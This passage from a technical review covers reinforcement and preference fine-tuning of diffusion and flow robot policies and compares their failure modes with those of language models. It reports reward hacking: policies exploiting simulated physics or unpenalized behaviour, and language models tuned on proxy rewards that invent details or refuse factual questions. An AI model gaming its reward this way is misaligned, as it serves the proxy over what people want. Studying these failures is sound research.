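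*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ratio but first standardizes the loss differences within each batch. The method keeps π0 frozen and tunes a second flow model, whose output π0 turns into robot commands. The combination averaged 87.2% on LIBERO, compared with 85.5% for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens. Standardizing stretches a tiny change in the policy to the same scale as a large one, so clipping the ratio no longer directly limits how far the policy moves.

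Both methods depend on the loss tracking the likelihood. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing their ratio with one computed from the denoising path, and found a rank correlation of only about 0.2. Near the end of training, the two ratios differed by less than 5% for at least 90% of the chunks, but that is weak reassurance when both are close to one. For example, ratios of 1.02 and 0.98 differ by about 4% but imply opposite changes in the action's likelihood. The path ratio isn't the exact action likelihood either, so the low correlation doesn't show which ratio is wrong.

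On Robomimic, RoboFFT matched or beat methods that train through the denoising path, despite its approximation. Its policy updates took 1/38 as long as DPPO's for diffusion policies, and about two-thirds as long as those of an earlier path-based method for flow policies. These figures exclude simulator time, so the saving over a whole training run is smaller.

### Credit within a chunk

DPPO's weights depend on a denoising step's position but not on what the step did. Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DIA*, train another critic on half-denoised chunks. If V_t(o, x_t) is the reward it expects from the chunk that x_t will become, then a step from x_t to x_s has the advantage

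A = V_s(o, x_s) − V_t(o, x_t).

If a partly denoised movement has an expected reward of 0.5 and the next denoising step raises it to 0.8, that step gets an advantage of 0.3, even if a later step makes the movement worse. This is close to the stepwise credit that Savani and colleagues use for images, except that a critic has to predict how the rest of the robot's task will go. DIA adds this advantage to the ordinary advantage for the whole action chunk.

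On Transport, DIA and DPPO succeeded about equally often (91% and 90%), but DIA's median completion time was 21% shorter. On a harder simulated task, assembling a lamp, the success rate rose from 35% with DPPO to 47% with DIA. Sohal and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on a physical robot.

### Learning on real robots

Simulators make it easy to collect thousands of attempts. A physical robot is slow, someone must reset the scene, and a bad action can break something. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore does most of the tuning on recorded attempts. After imitation, the robot collects a batch of attempts, and the policy trains on them with DPPO's two-level structure and a clipped objective. To guard against harmful updates, the method estimates the new policy's performance from recorded data. After several rounds, a short stage of online training deals with the remaining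 failures.

For most tasks, a person presses a key to give a reward of 1 for success. The table gives success rates over 50 real trials, except for the final result on placing oranges, which covers 100. The imitation column gives the results of a diffusion policy that receives 3D point clouds.

| Task | Imitation | After recorded attempts | After online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 64% | 90% | 100% |
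| Bowling | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| Pouring | 48% | 92% | 100% |
| Folding a towel | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Unscrewing | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| Placing an orange in a juicer | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Removing the orange | 76% | 86% | 100% |
| Folding a box | 48% | 96% | 100% |

A faster version, which generates each action in one step, succeeded in all 550 trials on seven of the tasks, including 250 in a row on the towel. After 50 successes in 50 trials, the failure rate could be as high as about 6%, but after 250 in 250 it could be no higher than about 1%. Training for all the tasks used 12.5 hours of human demonstrations and about 85 hours of robot attempts.

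Li and colleagues adapted RoboFFT to a similar sequence of training on recorded data and then online. Over 20 trials per task, the number of successes rose from 12 to 20 for picking up a toy eggplant, from 10 to 20 for inserting a peg, from 9 to 18 for pouring and from 5 to 17 for retrieving an object from a cabinet. To check whether the extra data alone could explain the gain, they also tested imitation with the same data on the eggplant task. It succeeded 14 times, while RoboFFT succeeded 18 times before any online training. This suggests that the reward helped, but a difference of four in 20 trials could be chance.

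*π∗0.6* (2025) takes a different approach, which needs no likelihood ratio. Its training method, RECAP, uses demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A value network estimates whether each action had an advantage above a threshold, and the VLA receives the answer as an extra input during training. In use, developers set this input to "good". By Bayes' rule, the policy then generates actions from

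p(x_0 | o, good) ∝ p(x_0 | o) P(good | x_0, o).

Bad attempts are useful here because they teach the model what the other label means. Classifier-free guidance can strengthen the effect. In the ideal case, it raises the last factor to a power w, which gives the KL-penalized optimum for the reward log P(good | x_0, o) with β = 1/w. If two equally common actions have a 90% and a 60% chance of being good, the first becomes 1.5 times as likely as the second at w = 1 and 58 times as likely at w = 10. According to *π∗0.6*, strong guidance can push actions to the extremes of their range and make the robot aggressive, so the method adjusts the threshold for a good action rather than relying on it.

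### How robot failures differ from image failures

Using measured success as the reward avoids errors from a learned scorer, but it covers only what the test checks. Gu and colleagues saw this problem on the humanoid. When they tuned only the planner, it learned to issue excessive commands, which made the robot less accurate, increased its contact forces and caused jerky movements, none of which the task reward penalized. Tuning the joint controller along with the planner cut the error in hand orientation by up to half compared with the original controller, and slowed the hands by an average of 15%.

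A simulator is also a proxy. The Gaussian policy that reached 88% in simulation and 0% on hardware had found movements that worked only under simulated physics. Much like a KL penalty on an image model, the imitation loss prevented the worst failure but limited what the policy could learn. DPPO used no such penalty and transferred better.

Rewards for partial progress can create new loopholes. For the block-pushing task, Lei and colleagues add three terms at each step: exp(−3e) − 1 for a pose error of e, −1 if the block has barely moved, and a penalty for abrupt changes in action. With an error of 0.1, a stationary block receives −1.26 per step, while a block that keeps moving at the same error receives −0.26 minus the smoothness penalty. A policy could therefore increase its reward by nudging the block back and forth near the target. The policy succeeded in all 50 trials, so it didn't end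 up doing this, but a rising total reward alone wouldn't have ruled it out.

Errors in learned values can also harm training. Several methods in Ren and colleagues' comparison train the policy to choose actions to which a critic assigns high values. Their performance often dropped at the start of tuning, probably because the critic's estimates for the pretrained policy's actions were inaccurate.

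The largest difference from image generation is that a robot's errors change what it observes next. If each of 100 chunks has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, the robot completes the task 37% of the time. But robots can recover from many mistakes, and tuning can teach them how. Ren and colleagues' tuned robot realigned a badly placed table leg before letting go, whereas the pretrained one pushed it down and let it topple. After missing a door handle, Gu and colleagues' humanoid stepped closer and tried again.

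### Is one good way of acting enough?

Diversity loss is less obviously a fault in robot policies than in image generators. People who generate several images usually want them to differ, but a robot needs only one good way to open a door. In a fully observed task with a fixed reward, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Diversity loss could still do harm if the preferred route is blocked, or if the policy stops exploring before it has found the best solution.

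Ren and colleagues studied this on the obstacle course. The demonstrations used two routes around the obstacles, and the reward favored only the topmost one, so training was supposed to remove the other. At the start of tuning, DPPO explored widely around the demonstrated paths, because each denoising step adds noise but also pulls the action back towards the demonstrations. The Gaussian policy scattered its movements with less structure. After tuning, DPPO tolerated noise in its actions better than the Gaussian policy and reached a near-optimal path from a wider range of starting positions. So concentrating on one route didn't make DPPO sensitive to small disturbances. But the test didn't cover a blocked route, when a second one would be useful.

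In one successful attempt with RoboFFT that Li and colleagues examined, the tuned policy's possible actions also changed around moments such as grasping and alignment. They became less varied, and a separately trained critic assigned them higher values. Less variety is desirable when only a narrow range of actions works. *VLA-RFT* (2025), which tunes a VLA in a world simulator, reports by contrast that the tuned policy's actions covered a broader range than the imitation policy's. The tuned policy also did better when the object, the target or the robot started in a different position. Both findings can be true, since a policy can respond to more situations and still act almost identically each time it meets the same one.

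Tests under changed conditions are mostly encouraging. Without further training, RL-100's policies averaged 90% success across six changes, including pouring water instead of nuts and handling a towel of an unfamiliar shape. They averaged 96% in five tests where people pulled or pushed the objects. These results cover only tuned policies, so they don't show whether tuning made the policies more or less robust. Chen and colleagues compared policies before and after tuning and found that the gains carried over to changed environments in ManiSkill and CALVIN, but not to new kinds of task in MetaWorld. Gu and colleagues raised success at unfamiliar starting positions from 0% to over 80%, but their tuning included those positions.

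None of these studies compared policies with equal success but different variety, so the effect of variety on robustness is still unclear. A failure to tell situations apart can also look like a loss of variety. In *D2PPO*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion policies can give similar observations nearly identical internal features, and then take the same action where different ones are needed. This happens during imitation, before any reward is used. Adding a loss that spreads the features apart improved pretraining results by an average of 22.7% on Robomimic.

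The evidence of harm to exploration is stronger. *ExToken* (2026) tracked a non-diffusion VLA as it trained from a single demonstration. Its attempts became increasingly alike, while success plateaued below the best achievable level. Staying close to the demonstrations can do similar harm. Ren and colleagues suspect this is why DPPO did slightly worse than the Gaussian policy on one version of the lamp task. In a simulated kitchen where no demonstration contained all four required steps in sequence, DPPO never completed the full task, while DIA moved further from the demonstrated behavior and completed it 69% of the time.

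## Tuning robot policies on preference pairs

A success test can't measure everything people want from a robot. The robot may stack two blocks but leave them crooked, or finish a job along a route its owner dislikes. People can show these preferences by comparing behaviors, or by taking over and showing the robot what it should have done. Both methods produce preference pairs, but fair pairs are much harder to get for robots than for images.

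### Why two attempts are hard to compare

Diffusion-DPO compares two outputs for the same input. Such pairs are easy to produce for an image prompt, but a robot's next input depends on its previous actions.

Suppose a robot makes two attempts at picking up a cup, both starting from the same scene. In the first, the gripper closes around the handle, and three seconds later the robot is lifting the cup. In the second, the gripper knocks the cup over, and three seconds later the robot is reaching down for it. Reaching down may be the right action at that point, even though the second attempt was worse.

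The same problem appears in the mathematics. DPO's formula for the reward contains β log Z(o), where o is now the observation, and this term cancels only if both actions respond to the same observation. Otherwise the margin is missing the term

β [log Z(o_w) − log Z(o_l)],

which depends on how promising the two situations were. Training would credit or blame the actions for that difference.

A robot also can't easily go back and try something else, because many physical actions are hard to undo. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses individually labeled actions instead of pairs. An operator takes over when the robot gets into trouble. The method labels the 10 actions before the takeover as undesirable and all others as desirable, then trains the policy with a loss much like Diffusion-KTO's. These labels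 are simple to collect but crude, since the real mistake may have come earlier.

### FDPP: a reward learned from comparisons

In *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025), a person compares two states from the robot's attempts, instead of two actions, and picks the better one. FDPP trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on 1,024 such pairs. The reward for an action chunk is the sum of the rewards of the states it leads through. The rest of the method resembles DPPO, with a policy gradient over the denoising steps. The new reward does not measure performance on the original task, so FDPP adds the same per-step KL penalty as DPOK to keep the policy from forgetting that task.

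In simulation, a policy that pushed a T-shaped block learned to keep its tool out of a forbidden corner. Its success rate fell from 98% to 90%, and an average attempt took 120 steps instead of 58, partly because the tool had to take a longer route. Two other preferences were compatible with the task's goal. When people preferred blocks stacked with their centers aligned, the final offset shrank from 3.9 cm to 0.9 cm, and success rose from 88% to 92%. A preference for matching angles reduced the final misalignment from 33° to 21° and raised success to 96%.

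In the block-pushing task, setting the KL weight too low greatly reduced task success, while setting it too high left the behavior almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues did not test FDPP on a physical robot.

*PrefPI* compares FDPP with other methods that received the same number of preference labels. With 50 labeled attempts per round, FDPP did poorly at raising the success rate of half-trained policies, possibly because 50 attempts are too few to train an accurate reward model. It was the best method on one of three tasks that required new behavior, but it used about twice as many robot attempts as the others.

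*PrefPI* proposes a method that doesn't need a reward model. A user picks the best attempts in each batch, and the policy learns to generate both the preferred attempts and successful attempts in general. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference between the two, as in π∗0.6. On a real arm, tuning with 150 labeled attempts raised the height at which the robot carried a cube from 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm.

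Another experiment gives some evidence that variety is useful to a robot. Two versions of π0.5 learned to carry a bowl at an average height of 15 cm, one from demonstrations between 12.5 and 17.5 cm and the other from demonstrations between 14 and 16 cm. After tuning for height, the more varied policy reached about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. The narrower one reached about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to roughly 50%.

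### GRAPE: comparing whole attempts

Two attempts from the same starting state are comparable as wholes, even if their later actions are not. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, apply the DPO loss at this level. The log-ratio of an attempt is

log [p_θ(attempt) / p_ref(attempt)] = Σ log [π_θ(x_j | o_j) / π_ref(x_j | o_j)],

summed over its actions x_j. The probability that the world responds to an action in a certain way is the same under both models, so it cancels.

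The pairs need no human labels. For each task the robot makes five attempts, and a score ranks them by success, the policy's log-likelihood and a set of costs. A language model writes the cost functions for each stage of the task, such as a penalty for getting too close to an obstacle. The best and worst attempts form a pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested the loss on OpenVLA, a token-based VLA, so their results provide little evidence about diffusion policies. The results do support comparing whole trajectories rather than single steps. On four familiar tasks with a real arm, GRAPE succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, compared with 20 for DPO on single steps and 18 for supervised tuning. Across 30 tasks, most of them with unfamiliar objects, scenes or instructions, the average success rates were 50.3% for GRAPE, 39.3% for single-step DPO and 32.3% for supervised tuning.

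Tuning with costs that favored safety cut the collision rate on the real robot from 53% to 30%. Tuning with costs that favored efficiency reduced the number of steps by 12% but raised the collision rate slightly, to 58%.

Comparing whole attempts pushes up the probability of every action in the better one, including mistakes. Long attempts also weaken the training signal, because DPO multiplies each update by 1 − σ(margin) and the margin is summed over the whole attempt. If each of 100 actions favors the better attempt by 0.05, the total margin is 5 and the factor is 0.007, so learning almost stops. For a single action with a margin of 0.05, the factor would be 0.49.

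### Pairs from the same situation

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, avoid the problem by rewinding the robot. When the operator sees a mistake, the robot moves back to where it was just before. A headset shows the camera image from that moment so that the operator can put the objects back in place. The operator then steers the robot through the correct movement. The failed segment and the correction therefore start from the same state, and the operator chooses how far back that state is.

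The failed segment and the correction diverge after the start, so each later state has an action from only one of them. Wu and colleagues construct the missing actions. For a state on the failed segment, the rejected action chunk is what the robot did next. To build the preferred chunk, they find the nearest point on the correction, comparing position, orientation and gripper opening. Each chunk lasts one second and has 50 steps. The first 35 steps follow a smooth curve onto the correction, and the last 15 follow the correction itself.

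States on the correction and in ordinary demonstrations have no rejected action, so the same action chunk serves as both preferred and rejected. The margin is then always zero, so these examples train the policy only through the other terms of the loss.

Nobody executes the constructed chunks before training, so some could be physically impossible, for example by passing through the wall of a USB socket. To lower this risk, Wu and colleagues don't build pairs from the last second of a failed segment, when a collision is most likely. In their tests, they could not trace any failures to a badly constructed chunk.

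Resetting the scene takes effort. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, avoid it by showing the operator the robot's planned movement in a headset, so that the operator can take over before anything goes wrong. The policy keeps making predictions while the operator is in control. Each prediction the operator rejects forms a pair with the actions the robot then executes from the same state.

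With five correction episodes per condition on four real tasks, this method averaged 70.3% success with a diffusion policy and 76.9% with a VLA. HG-DAgger, which imitates human corrections, averaged 44.0% and 57.8%. Some of the gain may come from the earlier interventions rather than the pairwise loss. That loss has no reference model, and its imitation term covers the original demonstrations but not the corrections, so it doesn't directly prevent the policy from fitting both actions in a pair worse than before.

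### Holding each implicit reward near zero

FlowPRO's loss starts from Flow-DPO. Let d(x) be the velocity error on action chunk x, averaged over times and noise draws. The implicit reward is

r(x) = (β/2) [d_ref(x) − d_θ(x)],

and the loss for a pair is

L_PRO = −log σ( r(x_w) − r(x_l) ) + R(r(x_w)) + R(r(x_l)), with R(r) = −½ log σ(r) − ½ log σ(−r).

The first term is ordinary Flow-DPO. R is lowest at r = 0 and rises symmetrically on either side, by about half a point per point of reward once r is far from zero.

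R comes from the language-model remedy for likelihood underdetermination, which treats all unlabeled answers as a single answer. Wu and colleagues show that this answer's probability does not have to be computed for robot actions. Any two points in a continuous space have a total probability of zero, so all the other actions together have a probability of one under both models, and their implicit reward is exactly zero. The rewards of the two labeled actions are still based on velocity errors instead of true likelihoods.

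If the implicit reward has fallen to −100 for the preferred action and −105 for the rejected one, the margin is 5 and the Flow-DPO loss is 0.007, close to its minimum. But the two R terms add 102.5. L_PRO is lowest when the rewards are about 0.76 and −0.76, so it sets a target for each reward as well as for the margin between them.

The full objective adds supervised training on the preferred action:

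L = ⅓ L_PRO + d_θ(x_w).

At Wu and colleagues' β of 3.5, the supervised term's effect on a preferred action is at least three times as strong as R's, so R can't stop the policy from fitting preferred actions better. In the full method, R mainly limits how far the rejected action's reward can fall.

### What happens without the added terms

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on a packing task in which two robot arms insert cosmetic containers into a holder. The starting policy had learned from 773 demonstrations, and a single round of tuning used 40 pairs of failed and corrected movements. They measured each success rate over 100 trials. In the unfamiliar trials, the objects started in areas that the demonstrations never covered.

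| Loss | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94% | 91% |
| Without the supervised term | 88% | 81% |
| Supervised term only | 90% | 75% |
| Flow-DPO with supervised term | 87% | 70% |
| Flow-DPO | 13% | 5% |

Training with Flow-DPO alone nearly destroyed the policy. The implicit reward of the preferred actions fell to around −100 during training, while the margin stayed positive throughout. By the formula for r, a reward of −100 means that the squared velocity error on the preferred action has grown by 57. A developer watching only the loss or the margin would have missed the problem. Flow-DPO also gets no gradient from demonstrations in which the preferred and rejected actions are identical, so the policy had little else to learn from.

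Adding R to Flow-DPO raised success from 13% to 88% without any supervised term, so the lack of this restraint caused most of the failures. The supervised term also prevented the collapse, by keeping the preferred action's reward high while the rejected action's reward continued to fall without limit. The result was slightly worse than supervised training alone, though differences of three and five points in 100 trials could be due to chance.

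The failed attempts helped once the loss included both terms. The full method beat supervised training by only four points from familiar positions, which could be due to chance, but by 16 points from unfamiliar ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning what to avoid helps the policy steer back from nearby mistakes. *PrefPI* reports that capping the rejected term, along with other changes, made repeated Diffusion-DPO tuning of robot policies much more stable.

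### Results on four tasks

The main comparison ran for three rounds on the packing task and three others: capping a pen in mid-air, plugging in a USB lamp, and packing a pencil case with a zipper. The operator collected a total of 90 to 161 pairs for each task. Wu and colleagues trained every method with three random seeds and ran 100 trials per seed. Each cell gives the success rate for π0 and then for π0.5.

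| Method | Packing | Pen cap | USB | Pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 88 / 86% | 83 / 86% | 80 / 82% | 83 / 85% |
| DAgger, separate buffer | 90 / 93% | 89 / 92% | 85 / 89% | 89 / 87% |
| π∗0.6, adapted | 94 / 92% | 91 / 94% | 90 / 93% | 90 / 88% |
| Trajectory-level loss | 92 / 95% | 94 / 93% | 87 / 91% | 88 / 90% |
| FlowPRO | 99 / 99% | 98 / 99% | 92 / 95% | 93 / 93% |

DAgger adds the corrections to the demonstrations and trains the policy to imitate both. The buffered version of DAgger samples the newest corrections more often, as FlowPRO does, and this change alone accounts for 40% to 47% of FlowPRO's average lead over DAgger.

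FlowPRO beat the next best method by two to five points in all eight comparisons. Its pooled lead over each baseline is statistically significant, even though the tests are based on only 100 trials per cell rather than the 300 that three seeds should give. FlowPRO was also the fastest in every comparison. With π0.5, it finished the packing task in 17 seconds on average, compared with 30 for DAgger.

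Two of the baselines differ from the published methods. The π∗0.6 version has no value network and takes its labels from the operator's pairs. The trajectory-level version sums FlowPRO's implicit reward over an attempt instead of using GRAPE's original loss. These changes make it easier to compare ways of using the same feedback, but the table doesn't rank the original systems. GRAPE had beaten DPO applied to single steps, but in this comparison the single-state loss did better. This is probably because both actions in a FlowPRO pair start from the same state.

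All the trials used one model of two-armed robot, and a person had to decide when and how far to rewind. Wu and colleagues leave mobile robots and multi-fingered hands to future work.

### Guidance at run time

Preference pairs can also steer a policy whose weights stay fixed. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first tunes π0.5 on 50 demonstrations per task and then freezes it. When the robot struggles to insert a plug, a person takes over. For each moment of the takeover, the frozen policy generates the chunk of actions it would have executed. The human's action is the preferred item in the pair, and the policy's chunk is the rejected one.

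A separate network F learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. At every denoising step, the sampler estimates the finished action as x̂_0 = x_t − t v_θ and changes the velocity to

v = v_θ − λ ∇F(o, x̂_0),

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. This shifts the action towards a higher score.

The Bradley-Terry loss trains F to score the better of two actions higher, but it does not specify the score's gradient around them, which guidance depends on. Tang and colleagues therefore add two penalties. One applies when the gradient on an intervention pair exceeds a limit, and the other pushes the gradient towards zero near demonstrated actions, where the policy needs no correction.

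Over four insertion tasks with 50 trials each, PreferenceFlow succeeded 90.5% of the time, compared with 69% for the frozen policy and 84.5% for fine-tuning the whole policy on the human takeovers. The difference between PreferenceFlow and fine-tuning, 181 successes against 169 in 200 trials each, could be due to chance.

The penalties mattered far more. At the same guidance strength, success fell to 15% without the limit on the gradient and to 5% without the penalty near demonstrations. With neither, the robot was too unstable to test. Weaker guidance raised those success rates to 81% and 74.5%, but with neither penalty it gave no gain over the frozen policy. As with Flow-DPO, the preference loss alone gave the right ordering but still produced bad actions.

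A simpler way to use F requires no gradients. The frozen policy generates five chunks, and the robot executes the one with the highest score. This succeeded 92% of the time, so gradient guidance did not succeed more often, although it needs only one sample per decision. *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (Mei, He and colleagues, 2026) also picks the best of five, but without preference pairs or a separate scorer. Its policy generates an estimate of success along with each chunk, and learns to make that estimate from both successful and failed stages of recorded attempts.

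A pair with a shared start still isn't perfectly fair because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the human reacts to what happens during the movement, while the robot's chunk depends only on the first observation. Short chunks limit the human's advantage. PreferenceFlow compares chunks lasting a third of a second, FlowPRO uses one second, and the method of Jiang and colleagues uses one and a half seconds.

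Neither *FlowPRO* nor *PreferenceFlow* tests the other's method, and their success rates come from different robots and tasks. Guidance is easier to undo, since setting λ to zero restores the original policy, but it needs an extra network at every decision. It also helps only where the frozen policy gets close enough for a small correction to complete the task. FlowPRO changes the policy and collects new corrections after each round, so later rounds can address mistakes the tuned policy still makes.

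## Do the results show that alignment techniques are general?

FlowPRO protects a robot policy with a restraint that researchers first devised for language models. Diffusion-DPO and Flow-GRPO also adapt language-model methods. These transfers suggest that alignment techniques are general, but "general" could mean two things.

Alignment techniques could be general in a weaker or a stronger sense. The weaker claim is that the training mathematics works for new kinds of output, which is true if someone can write a version of the loss for videos or robot actions and training with it raises the reward. The stronger claim is that a technique keeps a model doing what people want wherever developers use it. An image model that learns perfect lettering but ruins the rest of the picture supports the weaker claim and is evidence against the stronger one.

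### The argument for the stronger claim

Four premises would support it:

1. Language, image, video and robot models train on the same objective.
2. The substitutes for the likelihood serve that objective well enough.
3. The same failures recur in every domain, from the same causes.
4. Remedies found in one domain work in another.

If all four hold, developers who apply a technique to a new domain know roughly how it will fail and what to do about it. The argument is inductive, though, so a new domain could still bring a new failure.

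### A shared objective

Ma and colleagues survey diffusion models of text, images, robot actions, molecules and crystals, and find versions of DPO and GRPO across these fields. They also name three obstacles to using the tuned models in practice: fragile rewards, large output spaces that are hard to explore, and unstable training when rewards are rare.

The exact form of the loss seems to matter little. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that three losses have the same optimum, the reweighted reference model π_opt. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with these losses and with GRPO, keeping the likelihood estimate and the sampler fixed. All four runs ended between 0.94 and 0.96 on GenEval.

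In practice, many methods change the objective. DRaFT and DPPO leave out the KL penalty, GARDO repeatedly replaces the reference model, and Diffusion-DPO penalizes changes to paths instead of images. The reward r also stands for very different things, such as a person's choice between two texts or a key press after a robot succeeds. The formula is the same whether or not r captures what people want, so the methods' shared use of it supports only the weaker claim.

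### How well the substitutes work

Choi and colleagues compared two estimates of an image's log-likelihood. One adds up the Gaussian log-densities along the sampling path, as Flow-GRPO does. The other is a bound computed from the denoising loss on re-noised copies of the finished image. They conclude that the choice of estimate matters more than the choice of loss, and that the bound is better.

In their results, much of the improvement came from the sampler. With the same loss and a random sampler, the path estimate reached 0.92 on GenEval and the bound reached 0.90. Switching to a deterministic sampler, which the path estimate can't use, raised the bound's score to 0.96. With random sampling, training with the bound was 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, and with deterministic sampling it was 4.68 times as fast.

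The bound also worked best when its weights were changed so that it was no longer really a bound. For a straight-line flow, the correct weight on the squared velocity error at time t is (1 − t)/t. Choi and colleagues tried six versions of the estimate, and only the two with this weight failed to train stably and well. Ho and colleagues had seen something similar in pretraining, where the true bound gave better likelihoods but worse images. A substitute for the likelihood can therefore be useful for training without being accurate, which makes it hard to predict where else it will work.

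Reinforcement learning with this kind of bound doesn't always work for text. Diffusion language models write by filling in masked tokens over many steps, and their likelihood is also hard to compute. According to *GDSD* (2026), the method takes little compute and can be effective with as few as four random maskings per answer, but the bound's bias can make training collapse. Choi and colleagues tested only one image model and left video and diffusion language models to future work.

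For robots the evidence is mixed. RoboFFT succeeded even though its likelihood ratio correlated only weakly with the one from the denoising path.

### Over-optimization in language models

Researchers have measured reward over-optimization most precisely in language models, by letting a large reward model play the part of people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues had such a "gold" model label the training data for smaller proxy rewards, then trained language models against the proxies. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward follows

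R(d) = d (k_1 − k_2 log d),

where the constants depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain rises to a peak and then falls. With k_1 = 1 and k_2 = 0.4, it peaks at a divergence of about 20 and is gone by 148.

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to DPO and similar losses, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

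More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that training may spend. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The K worth spending grows with log M too. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

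Applying these numbers to images would be risky because Flow-GRPO and DPOK measure divergence between denoising paths, which can be much larger than the divergence between finished images.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn when they exploit a reward. They trained small language models against two proxy rewards, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, that were equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

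The two proxies produced nearly opposite faults. Models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time when asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Models trained against the Llama proxy did so much less often, but they left ordinary factual questions unanswered, 67% of them in one case and 98% in the other. The faults of image models also depend on the scorer, with a text reward producing huge letters and HPS producing garish colors.

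### Falling likelihood

DPO can make preferred answers less probable, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. This isn't always harmful. But in experiments with one-word answers, when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, the words that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one.

Once a preferred answer starts losing probability, it tends to keep losing it. In the main experiment of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data lost more in each of the next three. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to an implicit reward that isn't normalized over the answers missing from the data. This is close to the diagnosis of likelihood underdetermination, which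 also explains why errors rose under Diffusion-DPO and why Flow-DPO nearly destroyed the robot policy.

Language models compute exact likelihoods and still show this fault, so it can't come only from the likelihood substitutes that diffusion models use. The cause is a loss that depends only on the margin between preferred and rejected outputs. This is the best evidence that both kinds of model can fail for the same reason, although the failure can be worse in a diffusion model because its denoising errors can all rise together.

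### Lost variety

In language models, the usual sign of lost variety is entropy collapse, in which the model puts nearly all its probability on a few possible next tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which training makes more likely, and controls it by changing those tokens' weight in the loss.

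This comes from the same pressure that Jena and colleagues describe for images. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes that pressure to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty opposes but doesn't remove. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network usually can't represent π_opt exactly. When β is small, the best distribution it can represent may then produce a few correct answers very reliably, even though π_opt is varied.

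The KL penalty also only weakly discourages language models from dropping outputs that the reference model produces. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the divergence in both directions as β increased. KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), the direction that training penalizes, fell sharply. KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is large when the tuned model drops such outputs, fell much more slowly.

But developers who relied on entropy to detect lost variety in a flow model would see nothing wrong, because its sampling entropy never changes.

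### Long answers and slow clips

Raters tend to prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence of this and cites work showing that preference tuning greatly magnifies even a slight bias towards length in the data. Language models used as judges also tend to prefer longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, among answers to the same medical question, doubling the length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, length was associated with 14% to 30% of the reward that had no matching gain in quality.

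The closest counterpart in video to the preference for long answers is the preference for slow clips. In both cases, raters favor a trait that often accompanies quality, and training then pushes it too far. But raters choose slow clips because current generators spoil fast ones, so this bias should shrink as generators improve, whereas no similar change would make raters stop favoring long answers.

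### The failures compared

The table covers the four failures in each domain. A dash means that none of the studies described so far gives direct evidence.

| Failure | Output | Cause | Measurement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward over-optimization | Language | Errors in the reward model | Gold reward model | KL penalty, which limits the fall |
| | Images | Errors in the scorer, one-sided clipping | Unseen scorers, human ratings | KL penalty, corrected clipping |
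| | Video | Scorers that ignore or penalize motion | Amount of motion | Motion-aware scorer, outside videos |
| | Actions | Success test that ignores force and smoothness | Contact force, accuracy, real trials | Tuning the joint controller as well |
| Diversity loss | Language | Maximizing expected reward | Token entropy, success over many attempts | Reweighting tokens with positive advantages |
| | Images | Maximizing expected reward, modes that sampling misses | Distances between image features | Rewards for variety, protected early steps |
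| | Video | – | Spread of features within a group | Entropy computed on image features |
| | Actions | – | Similarity of attempts | – |
| Poorer fit to preferred outputs | Language | Loss that depends only on a margin | Probability of preferred answers | Added likelihood term |
| | Images | Loss that depends only on a margin | Denoising error on preferred images | Anchor, weaker push from rejected images |
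| | Video | – | – | – |
| | Actions | Loss that depends only on a margin | Implicit reward of preferred actions | Supervised term, limit on each reward |
| Raters' shortcuts | Language | Preference for long answers | Scores at different lengths | Length correction, with side effects |
| | Images | – | – | – |
| | Video | Artifacts in fast clips | Amount of motion | Pairs with the same movement |
| | Actions | – | – | – |

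Nine of the 12 empty cells are for video and actions, so the claim that failures recur "in every domain" goes beyond the evidence.

### Which remedies travel

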